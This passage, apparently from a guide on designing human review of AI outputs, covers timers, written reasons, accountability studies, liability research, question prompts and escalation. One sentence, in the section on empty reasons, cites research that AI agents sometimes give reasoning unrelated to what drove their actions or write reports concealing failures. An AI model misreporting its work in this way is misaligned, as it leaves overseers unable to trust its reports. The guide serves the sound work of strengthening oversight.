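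Logs can show whether reviewers turn to something else during the wait. If a large share of approvals arrive within a second or two of the timer's end, many reviewers probably decided earlier or weren't looking. Bursts of approvals suggest that someone opened several cases in separate tabs and let the timers run at once. Long waits with no scrolling and no opened documents can also be a sign of inattention, except on cases that fit on one screen. A timer that pauses when the case is off the screen prevents reviewers from running several timers at once or checking email during the wait, but it can't keep them off their phones.

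These signs aren't proof, since a careful reader may sit still and a quick one may finish early. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a better test. If a 30-second timer doesn't change that share, the team should remove the timer.

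## Requiring the reviewer to give written reasons

A timer shows how long a case was open but not what the reviewer did during that time. If the reviewer has to write down why she approved or rejected the output, a colleague can check her reason against the case. A team should decide how written reasons are supposed to help before adding a box for them, because that determines the form's design.

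### What the writing is supposed to do

Having to write a reason could make the reviewer look for evidence. A clerk who must name the policy clause that excludes a claim has to open the policy, and she may find no such clause. This works only if the form asks for something specific before she decides. The written record is secondary, and answering a good question in her head might work as well.

A reviewer may also be more careful if she expects someone to read her reasons. In that case, the reader matters more than the wording of the form. She has to know who will read her reasons and believe that they will. If nobody does, the effect will probably fade as reviewers find out.

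Writing a reason also takes effort, which makes any option that requires one less attractive, even if the reason is worthless and nobody reads it. Requiring a reason for only one of two options therefore pushes reviewers towards the other, whether or not the designer intended this.

### Accountability for accuracy, process and outcome

In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, students monitored simulated flight instruments, and some had a computer aid that told them when to act. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. On average, they still followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events.

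Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, made people accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for other aspects did not have the same protective effect. A reviewer who has to explain a long queue but never a wrong approval is accountable mainly for speed, so she may not get this protection.

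A thesis by Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was 60% accurate than with one that was 80% accurate, but there was no such difference among students the researchers had made accountable.

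In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so the experimenters' request may have added little, and the same could be true of doctors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of experimental condition, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

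The form of accountability also matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, distinguish accountability for the process, where people must explain how they reached a decision, from accountability for the outcome, where others judge them by the result. They conclude that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and the process and whose opinion they don't know. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it, and people who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it.

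A reviewer who approves everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time will have good outcomes in 95% of her cases without having read any of them. This favours process accountability, which here means asking the reviewer how she checked the output. However, *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, treats it as an open question whether scrutinising the process leads to more accurate judgments than scrutinising the outcome alone.

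Having an audience can also harm a reviewer's judgment. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who anticipate a third party's preferences sometimes make worse decisions. If the manager who bought the AI reads all the reasons, reviewers may expect that manager to prefer that they agree with it.

### A trial of written reasons for antibiotics

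The best field evidence comes from a trial that involved no AI. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. The trial tested ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds, flu and other infections that antibiotics rarely help.

*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses, an alert summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to type a reason, with no ready-made answers. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician left the box empty, the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".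 Cancelling the order required no reason. The alert did not appear for patients with certain other conditions that might make the guideline inapplicable.

The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive this intervention, a list of alternative treatments, emails comparing clinicians with their best-performing colleagues, any combination of these, or none. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% with required reasons and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the researchers attributed only about 7 percentage points of the improvement to the written reasons. A university news article, Hedt and Gersema's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, reports a reduction of 16 to 18 points relative to the control group, but those figures don't subtract the control group's 11-point fall.

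An earlier pilot shows even more clearly why a team needs a control group. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that prescribing for these diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but found no significant link between the drop and any of the interventions. A team that compared only the rates before and after would have credited the form with a drop of nearly 20 percentage points.

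The researchers then stopped the interventions and waited a year. The table gives inappropriate prescribing rates from Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). Its starting figures differ slightly from the original results.

| | When the interventions stopped | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
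| Written reasons | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After a year, practices that had required reasons no longer differed from the control group, while those that had received comparisons still prescribed less. The researchers suggest that the effect of the comparisons lasted because it did not depend on prompts in the record, and that careful prescribing may have become part of those clinicians' professional self-image. Clinicians who had to give reasons apparently prescribed less only while the box was there, so a team that finds a similar form useful should expect to keep using it.

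The trial shows that requiring a reason can change what experienced professionals do in ordinary work over many months. Persell and colleagues expected the alert to work by signalling what clinicians ought to do, exposing their reasons to colleagues, and making it easier not to prescribe. Every clinician who saw the alert received all three influences, so the trial does not show why their behaviour changed.

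The trial also doesn't show that written reasons help people notice a machine's mistakes. The guideline had already identified the choice that was usually wrong, so the researchers could require a written reason for that choice and count how often clinicians made it. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, nobody knows in advance which approvals are wrong, and requiring a reason for every approval would mostly interrupt correct ones.

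### Which choice should need a reason

Persell and colleagues deliberately made one choice harder. A screen that asks for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI similarly makes overriding harder than accepting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

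A small calculation shows how the effort could change decisions. Suppose there are two possible answers, a right decision is worth *V* minutes of effort to the reviewer, and writing a reason takes *w* minutes. Let *r* be her estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong. If only overrides need a reason, she gains by overriding when

*r* > 1/2 + *w* / (2*V*)

If *V* is ten minutes and *w* is two, the threshold is 60%, so she will approve an output she thinks has a 55% chance of being wrong. If only approvals need a reason, the sign changes and the threshold falls to 40%, so she will reject some outputs she thinks are probably right. Requiring reasons only for rejections tends to lower the catch rate, while requiring them only for approvals tends to lower the keep rate. Neither design changes how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

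Overrides are rare, so asking reviewers to explain only their overrides saves time. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers without friction rejected 38 and approved 962. At one minute per reason, explaining every rejection takes 38 minutes and explaining every approval takes 16 hours. Requiring reasons for both keeps the threshold at 50%, but it takes too long for anything beyond a small number of serious cases.

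In judgment-first review, the reviewer enters her answer before seeing the AI's, so she can't avoid writing a reason by agreeing with it. The software can ask for a reason only when the two answers differ, and ask for it whether she keeps her answer or switches to the AI's. This treats both choices equally with less writing. It doesn't catch cases where both make the same mistake, and a team would have to test whether the reasons improve her final choice.

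Sometimes a team wants approval to take more effort than refusal. As with a block, requiring a reason only for approval makes sense when a mistaken refusal would do much less harm than a mistaken approval.

### Blame for disagreeing with AI

Some reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI before they open the form. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), an Axios article, reports that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study it draws on is by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025).

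According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When AI wasn't mentioned, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had found it, 72.9% did, according to Bettelheim, and in a similar case about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% did. Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

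*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

| | Standard dose recommended: accepted | Standard dose recommended: rejected | Non-standard dose recommended: accepted | Non-standard dose recommended: rejected |
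|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

Among 248 German physicians, whose profession supplies the expert witnesses German courts rely on, the ratings for the standard dose were 6.03 and 5.31. All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice, but whether the doctor accepted or rejected non-standard advice made no meaningful difference. The result for American adults replicates *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario.

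These are reactions to short written cases, not verdicts, and every patient in them had come to harm. A doctor who correctly overrides the AI rarely has to defend it in court. Even so, doctors who know about such findings may reasonably fear a mistaken override more than a mistaken approval. If that fear adds a cost *L* to a mistaken override, the threshold becomes

*r* > (*V* + *w* + *L*) / (2*V* + *L*)

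With *L* at ten minutes and the other figures unchanged, overriding the AI is worthwhile only if the doctor is at least 73% sure it is wrong. Requiring reasons only for approvals would lower that threshold to 60%. A hospital that requires reasons only for overrides therefore adds friction to the choice its doctors already have most reason to avoid.

The review procedure can also affect blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later study by Bernstein's group, in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI found. About 75% held the radiologist liable when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. This is a legal argument for judgment-first review, whatever its effect on accuracy.

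AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that the researchers stress careful documentation. A note that gives the evidence for an override would probably help a doctor show that she acted reasonably, but it could also help the patient's lawyer if it shows that she overlooked something. None of these studies varied what the doctor had written, so its effect on jurors is unknown.

### A weak form and a better one

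Suppose a homeowner files an insurance claim for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The AI recommends refusing it because the policy excludes slow leaks. A plumber's report in the file states that the pipe burst overnight, so the recommendation is wrong.

| | Weak form | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | After the clerk clicks "Override" | Before she can either pay or refuse |
| What she enters | A choice from a menu: "Disagree with AI", "Customer circumstances" or "Other" | The fact that decides the claim, with the document and page, and the strongest evidence for the opposite decision |
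| Who reads it | Nobody in particular | A named claims auditor, who reads one note in 20 without seeing the AI's recommendation |
| What approval requires | One click | The same two entries |

With the weak form, the clerk can refuse the claim without opening the file, and an auditor can't learn from the menu why she disagreed. With the better form, she has to find evidence of a slow leak before she can refuse, and she should come across the plumber's report while looking. A useful entry might be "Burst overnight, plumber's report, page 2", followed by "Old stain under sink, photo 4". Because the auditor doesn't see the AI's recommendation, the clerk can't satisfy the auditor just by agreeing with it.

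The better form might take two minutes, so it suits large or disputed claims more than routine ones. Asking for opposing evidence may also lead some clerks to change correct decisions, so a team should test the form on correct outputs as well as planted errors.

### How empty reasons show in the records

Reviewers under pressure will find phrases that fit every case, such as "Reviewed and agree". A team can detect these by removing names and numbers from the reasons and counting how many repeat an earlier entry by the same person. Similar cases also produce similar reasons, so repetition alone proves little. A better test is to give a colleague one reason and five case files and ask which file the reason belongs to. If colleagues pick the right file only about one time in five, the reasons contain nothing specific to the case.

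Reviewers can also avoid the box altogether. In the antibiotic trial, the diagnosis triggered the alert, so a clinician could have avoided the alert by recording a different diagnosis. If a team exempts some categories from its form, it should check whether more cases are assigned to those categories after it introduces the form.

A reason that the reviewer writes after choosing can be more specific and accurate than a stock phrase and still have had no influence on her choice. The order of events in the log is the best clue. If she selects an answer and writes her reason before opening the document she cites, or never opens it, she was probably justifying a choice she had already made. Writing 300 reasons without once changing her mind is also suspicious, although a reviewer who checks thoroughly before writing would leave the same record. Planted errors help to distinguish the two, because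 the thorough reviewer should catch more of them.

Finally, the reviewer may let an AI write the reason, either by pasting in the explanation that came with the output or by asking a chatbot for a new one. The pasted explanation is not an independent check, and it may not describe how the AI reached its answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that AI agents sometimes give reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions, or write reports that conceal failures.

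A reason copied from the AI's explanation often appears in the log as a whole paragraph pasted at once, or shares long runs of words with the explanation. But a careful reviewer may also paste a sentence from the file as evidence. A planted error can show whether a reviewer copied the AI's explanation, if that explanation cites a page that doesn't support it. A reviewer who checked the page will object, while one who copied the explanation will repeat the false citation.

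## Putting questions to the reviewer and making checks easier

A reviewer who has to give reasons still has to work out where to look. A question can direct her to one part of the output, such as an assumption it depends on or a source it should match. Danry and colleagues (2023), for example, framed AI explanations as questions. In the case of the ruined kitchen floor, the clerk would see a question about whether the leak was a slow one, instead of a statement that the claim fails because the policy excludes slow leaks.

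Answering takes effort, so asking a question still adds friction. A designer can also reduce the effort of checking, for instance by putting the relevant page of the plumber's report next to the recommendation.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show the user a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice its flaws. Their 214 participants each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a reorganised set of council minutes and a news summary. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so all participants saw the same text. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which the draft followed. The errors were a wrong step in the plan for the product analysis, a missing step in the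 one for the minutes and irrelevant steps in the one for the news summary.

Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. They then did one of four things, depending on their group:

- **Assumptions** (45 people): they picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- **What if** (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered how the result would change if it failed or was altered.
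- **Both** (59 people): they answered the assumptions prompt and then the "what if" prompt.
- **No prompt** (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback on them. The researchers compared this feedback with the planted error to score overreliance. Accepting a flawed plan or draft counted as overreliance on that task, and rejecting a sound one counted as underreliance. For a separate accuracy score, participants had to recognise the planted error, so complaining about a draft's tone would not have counted.

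| Measure | Significant difference | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lower with assumptions than with "what if" | *V* = 0.19 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of feedback | Higher with assumptions than with "what if" | *V* = 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More common with assumptions than with no prompt | *V* = 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More common with assumptions than with "what if" | *V* = 0.12 | 0.03 |
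| Mental demand of the prompt | Lower with assumptions than with both | *r* = 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness of the prompt | Higher with both than with assumptions | *r* = 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Helpfulness of the prompt | Higher with both than with "what if" | *r* = 0.10 | 0.01 |

Cramér's *V* ranges from 0 (no association) to 1. In groups of this size, a *V* of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points in overreliance. That would be a useful reduction from a prompt that didn't detectably increase the overall workload people reported.

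The assumptions prompt led to less overreliance than the "what if" prompt, and Ghosh and colleagues call it the most effective of those they tested. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful. But no group, including the one that got both prompts, differed significantly in overreliance from the people who simply clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the "what if" prompt than for adding a prompt at all.

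Users found the "what if" prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried both, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred "what if".

The paper's main tests treat a participant's judgments on different tasks as independent, but its appendix also reports a model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person. In that model, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompt and 58% for "what if". This is the reverse of the order in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

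The most likely reason is that the model counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. It also shows people being more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the main analysis found them less accurate. If the labels are swapped, the model supports the assumptions prompt. Until someone confirms this, the prompt is a promising candidate for teams to test on their own planted errors.

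### Why a question about assumptions might work

People in the interviews often went back to the source documents to answer the prompts. Seven of the 12 had not opened those documents before they saw the AI's plan and draft. One participant skimmed the draft of the product analysis and didn't know how to begin checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a step that seemed to assume the AI had information the documents didn't contain, which turned a vague doubt into an objection that could be checked.

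Ghosh and colleagues think that assumptions are easier to examine because each one belongs to a visible step, whereas a "what if" question makes the reviewer imagine a change and follow its consequences through the whole plan. Some participants found this tiring, and one said it interrupted their thinking.

However, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions options separately for each step, while the "what if" questions came from a template. The advantage may therefore come from asking about something specific rather than from the kind of reasoning the prompt was meant to encourage. A reviewer can do more with a specific question, such as "What does step 3 assume about who wrote these reviews?", than with a generic one, such as "What would happen if this step failed?"

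Both prompts also start from a step that is in the plan, so they may not help a reviewer notice a missing step. Asking what the finished work must contain and which step produces it would probably be better for that.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit account in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the error by tracing the path, without solving the maze.

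In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. People who saw only the suggested exit overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the smallest ones. Explanations made no notable difference at either size, although the researchers had expected an improvement on the medium mazes. On the largest mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that they also raised accuracy.

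A simple condition shows why the size of the maze should matter. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and *B* the value to her of avoiding a wrong answer. A check that always exposes an error is then worth up to *q*·*B* of her effort. She can check by doing the task herself, at cost *C*ₛ, or by using the explanation, at cost *C*ₑ. An explanation changes her decision to check only when

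*C*ₑ < *q*·*B* < *C*ₛ

If doing the task takes less effort than *q*·*B*, the reviewer would have checked the answer even without the explanation. If even using the explanation takes more effort than *q*·*B*, she ignores it and accepts the answer.

Suppose a participant believes the AI is wrong one time in five, and she would spend up to 100 seconds to avoid a wrong answer. A check is then worth up to 20 seconds of her time. The times in this table are invented.

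| Maze | Solving it | Tracing a highlighted path | Following written directions | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 15 seconds | Checks, with or without an explanation |
| Large | 90 seconds | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | Checks only if the path is highlighted |

The other studies tested further predictions of the account. The researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which take more work to follow, or made errors more obvious by changing the path's colour after it crossed a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use. In a study with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for right answers rose. In another, with 76 people, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when these were easier to understand and when the maze was harder.

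Making a check easier can therefore be better than making acceptance harder. Suppose a check takes 25 seconds but is worth only 20 seconds of the reviewer's time to her, so she skips it. The designer could add a ten-second penalty for accepting without checking, or shorten the check to 15 seconds. Either change would make checking the better choice for her, but with the penalty each check would still take 25 seconds. The penalty is also hard to apply, because software usually can't tell whether she has checked.

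Easier checks also help reviewers accept right answers. If a reviewer can see that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, she has a good reason to accept it. The keep rate should therefore fall less than it would under a design that only makes her more suspicious, provided the explanation distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

Some designers deliberately make explanations incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues describe these partial explanations as a forcing function, since they leave the user to work out what is missing. Similarly, a teacher might give a student only the first two lines of a solution, which may get her to finish it herself instead of copying it.

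De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) studied partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. Ghosh and colleagues cite the paper among work showing that explanations designed to provoke thought can reduce overreliance. On the cost-benefit account, the effect of a partial explanation should depend on which part is missing. If a reviewer has to work out half of a path herself, checking takes her longer. But in one version of the maze explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues ended the highlighted path at the wall the AI had wrongly crossed, to make the error more obvious.

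Partial explanations may suit training, where people are meant to learn to do the task without the AI. In a review queue, a team should compare how well reviewers catch planted errors with partial and full explanations before it withholds evidence that the software could show.

### Showing the case for both answers

Unlike most AI explanations, the maze explanations had a visible fault whenever the answer was wrong. A language model can write a fluent, plausible argument for a wrong answer. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) compared ways of using language models on clinical cases and found that the models gave explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words. A doctor who reads only one of these explanations can't tell from its quality whether the decision is right.

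One remedy is to also show her the other argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people, who each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer, then questioned an AI model as much as they liked before answering again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

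People who had read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not. They did not improve significantly more between their first and final answers, and copying the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, and the researchers found no comparable loss in accuracy on the questions it got right. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

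The two arguments also made people defer less to the model overall. After talking to it, someone who started at 50% confidence in its answer would typically end at about 83% without the arguments and about 74% with them. There was no significant evidence that the arguments made people better at adjusting their confidence according to whether the model was right. People's final probabilities were also less accurate with the arguments, probably because the model was usually right and they gave its answers too little weight.

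Participants ended with the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. Even 38% slightly overstates their success, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Cross-examination can evidently work, but it depends on the AI contradicting itself, so it doesn't help the reviewer catch an error that the model defends consistently.

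Giving the reviewer an argument for each option suits a decision with two real options and evidence that she can weigh, such as whether a contract clause covers a late delivery. It is less useful when she lacks the knowledge to judge either argument. It can also make a settled question look open. If the contract gives the delivery date as 4 March, she needs to see that date, and an argument for 11 March would waste her time.

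### Questions written by the AI

A team with thousands of different outputs can't write a question for each, so it may ask an AI to write them. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who each researched 48 questions online over several weeks. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its supporting argument. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

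For example, the task in one item was to pick which of two Lojban sentences, differing only in one verb, meant that the speaker could do nothing but cry at a funeral. The suggested questions began with the meaning of each verb, which a reviewer would need to look up. The four that followed, about phrasing and idiom, were less important.

The suggested questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with the questions did significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave, the researchers offered $15 for each right answer and allowed more time for research, and the difference disappeared.

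Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A reviewer with 20 minutes could easily spend ten minutes on questions that don't help. The group with the questions also moved less far towards GPT-4's answers than the other group when the answers were right, but just as far when they were wrong.

Online research itself made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. After reading a long argument, they could easily find a page that supported part of it and mistake this for support for the conclusion. Asking reviewers "Is this claim true?" makes that mistake easy, because most of the claims in a wrong argument may be true. It would be better to ask reviewers which fact decides between the two answers.

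A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. This may be a sign that people who are good at research do worse when they start from the AI's answer, which would support judgment-first review for them, but the group is too small to be more than a hint.

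Ghosh and colleagues also used questions from a language model and got a more encouraging result. Each multiple-choice question was about a single step, and people could answer it by looking at the material on the screen. A team that generates questions automatically should have experts judge a sample before reviewers see them, and should keep the list short, because one good question is probably more useful than six of which two are good.

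### Does forcing make automation bias worse?

Chappidi and colleagues warn that forcing functions "may actually exacerbate automation bias", citing *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024). That study did not find such an effect, but it found a kind of error that tests with fixed answers can't reveal.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 employees of their own company to write replies to questions about personnel policies, such as parental leave and travel. Each participant had a policy document, averaging 555 words, and a suggested reply from a language model. In four of the eight tasks, the suggestion was a hallucination, meaning that it sounded relevant but the document didn't support it. Each person had one of three forcing functions, which appeared in half of their tasks:

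- **Read first:** participants saw the document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight:** a coloured overlay marked the sentences in the document that were most similar to the AI's reply.
- **Formulate:** participants wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's, and could then keep it, take the AI's or combine them.

Hallucinations reduced the quality of the final replies from 5.77 to 4.34 on a scale based on six yes-or-no questions. None of the forcing functions significantly reduced or increased this damage. The study could hardly have detected a change in overreliance, because people used the AI's text in only 13% of the tasks where it was wrong (about 18 cases across three designs), compared with 92% where it was right.

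The clearest sign of a possible harmful effect came from tasks without a forcing step, where people in the "formulate" group used the AI's text 61% of the time and people in the "highlight" group 42%. The difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09). Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who had been made to write their own replies relied on the AI to save effort once writing was optional. But these figures include tasks where the AI was right and using its text was sensible. If the effect is real, a team that adds friction to some cases should also measure the catch rate on the others.

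Chappidi and colleagues also mention evidence that people can rely on AI too little. In a study by Bo and others, a language model gave people guidance but left them to work out the answer, and they discarded its advice disproportionately often. A design that demands too much work may protect people from the AI's wrong answers but also keep them from benefiting from its right ones.

The policy study shows that reviewers of text do more than accept or reject it. Some participants had a correct reply and added the AI's wrong one to it. One final reply about hotels told the employee that she could of course use the company credit card, then explained that bookings for personal travel go on a personal card. Another participant, in the "formulate" group, first replied, "I am sorry but I do not have that information," then replaced this with an unsupported warning about losing benefits after seeing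 the AI's suggestion.

A screen that lets people combine two texts should therefore make them deal with any contradiction between the texts first. The team also has to score the final text, since a reviewer whose reply contains both the right rule and the wrong one has not caught the error. Counting clicks on the "copy" button would miss many cases, because people never pressed it in 45 of the 142 tasks where they had used the AI's text.

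Some participants liked how quickly the highlighting let them find the relevant passage, but one complained that it almost never marked the part that contained the answer. This is predictable when the software looks for sentences that resemble the AI's reply. If the reply is wrong, those sentences may be the ones the AI misapplied, and highlighting them makes it easier to find apparent support for the error. The software should instead search for passages relevant to the employee's question, without using the AI's reply.

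### A question for one reply

Suppose an employee asks whether she can put a hotel for a private trip on her company card. The AI drafts a reply that says yes, but the travel policy requires a personal card. A personnel officer has to approve the reply before it goes out.

A good prompt here would be "Which sentence in the policy says how to pay for a hotel on a private trip?" The screen marks a few passages that match the employee's question, with the full policy open beside them. The officer clicks a sentence or chooses "None". The software then shows her choice next to the draft, and she sends the draft, corrects it or writes a new reply.

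This question suits the output because a written rule decides the matter. An assumptions prompt would fit a plan better, since a plan can rest on premises that no document confirms or contradicts. Showing the officer arguments for both answers would give her a plausible case for the company card, which the policy has already ruled out. Writing her own reply first would protect her from the AI's influence, but it is more work than finding one sentence. Some of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants also still added the AI's error after writing their own answer.

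The marked passages also make the check quick enough to be worth doing. At 240 words a minute, a 555-word policy takes about 2.3 minutes to read, while three 60-word passages take 45 seconds. If one draft in ten is wrong and avoiding an error is worth ten minutes to the officer, a check is worth up to a minute of her time, which is enough to read the passages but not the whole policy.

The "None" option is necessary because some questions have no answer in the document. In one of Ashktorab and colleagues' tasks, an employee asked how many days of maternity leave she would get. The correct reply was that the writer didn't know and she should speak to her manager. Without "None", the officer would have to click the most similar sentence, and might then take it as support for the AI's number.

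The team should plant errors that test this design's weak points. In some tests, the marked passages should omit the deciding sentence, to show whether officers ever look further. In others, the draft should contain a second claim that the question doesn't cover, such as a wrong deadline for expenses. If officers find the right sentence about the card but send the wrong deadline, the prompt has narrowed their attention too much, and each claim that could cause harm needs its own source beside it.

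## Choosing which cases get the closer review

Finding one sentence in a policy may take a reviewer only 45 seconds, but at that rate 1,000 outputs take more than twelve hours. A team with less time than that has to rush its reviews or skip some of them. With selective escalation, the team divides a fixed amount of reviewer time unevenly, so spending more time on some outputs leaves less for the others.

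### Dividing ten hours of review

In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers have 600 minutes. They can review every output for 36 seconds, or review the riskiest 200 for three minutes each and let the other 800 through unreviewed. A 36-second review catches 20% of errors and a three-minute review catches 55%.

| Plan | Errors among the reviewed outputs | Errors caught |
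|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 for 36 seconds | 50 | 10 |
| Review the riskiest 200 for three minutes, if they hold 70% of all errors | 35 | about 19 |
| Review the riskiest 200 for three minutes, if they hold 30% of all errors | 15 | about 8 |

Which plan is better depends on how well the team can predict where the errors are. Escalation catches more errors when the riskiest 200 cases contain more than 20/55, or 36%, of them. A random 200 would contain about 20%, so the ranking has to do nearly twice as well as chance. The break-even share doesn't depend on the total number of errors, provided the two catch rates stay the same.

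Reviewing fewer outputs also gives reviewers fewer chances to spoil right ones. At a keep rate of 98%, the quick review spoils 19 of the 950 right outputs. The longer review spoils only eight or nine, even at a keep rate of 95%, because most right outputs never reach a reviewer. A team that wants to avoid spoiling right outputs might therefore escalate even if its ranking falls a little short of 36%.

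### When an output is worth escalating

The basic rule is to escalate an output when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the review. Let *r* be the probability that the output is wrong, *c* the probability that closer review would catch the error, *M* the cost of missing it and *T* the cost of the review. Escalation pays when

*r*·*c*·*M* > *T*

Suppose missing an error is as bad as losing 100 minutes of reviewer time. Leaving aside spoiled outputs, a three-minute review that catches 55% of errors is then worthwhile if the output has more than a 5.5% chance of being wrong.

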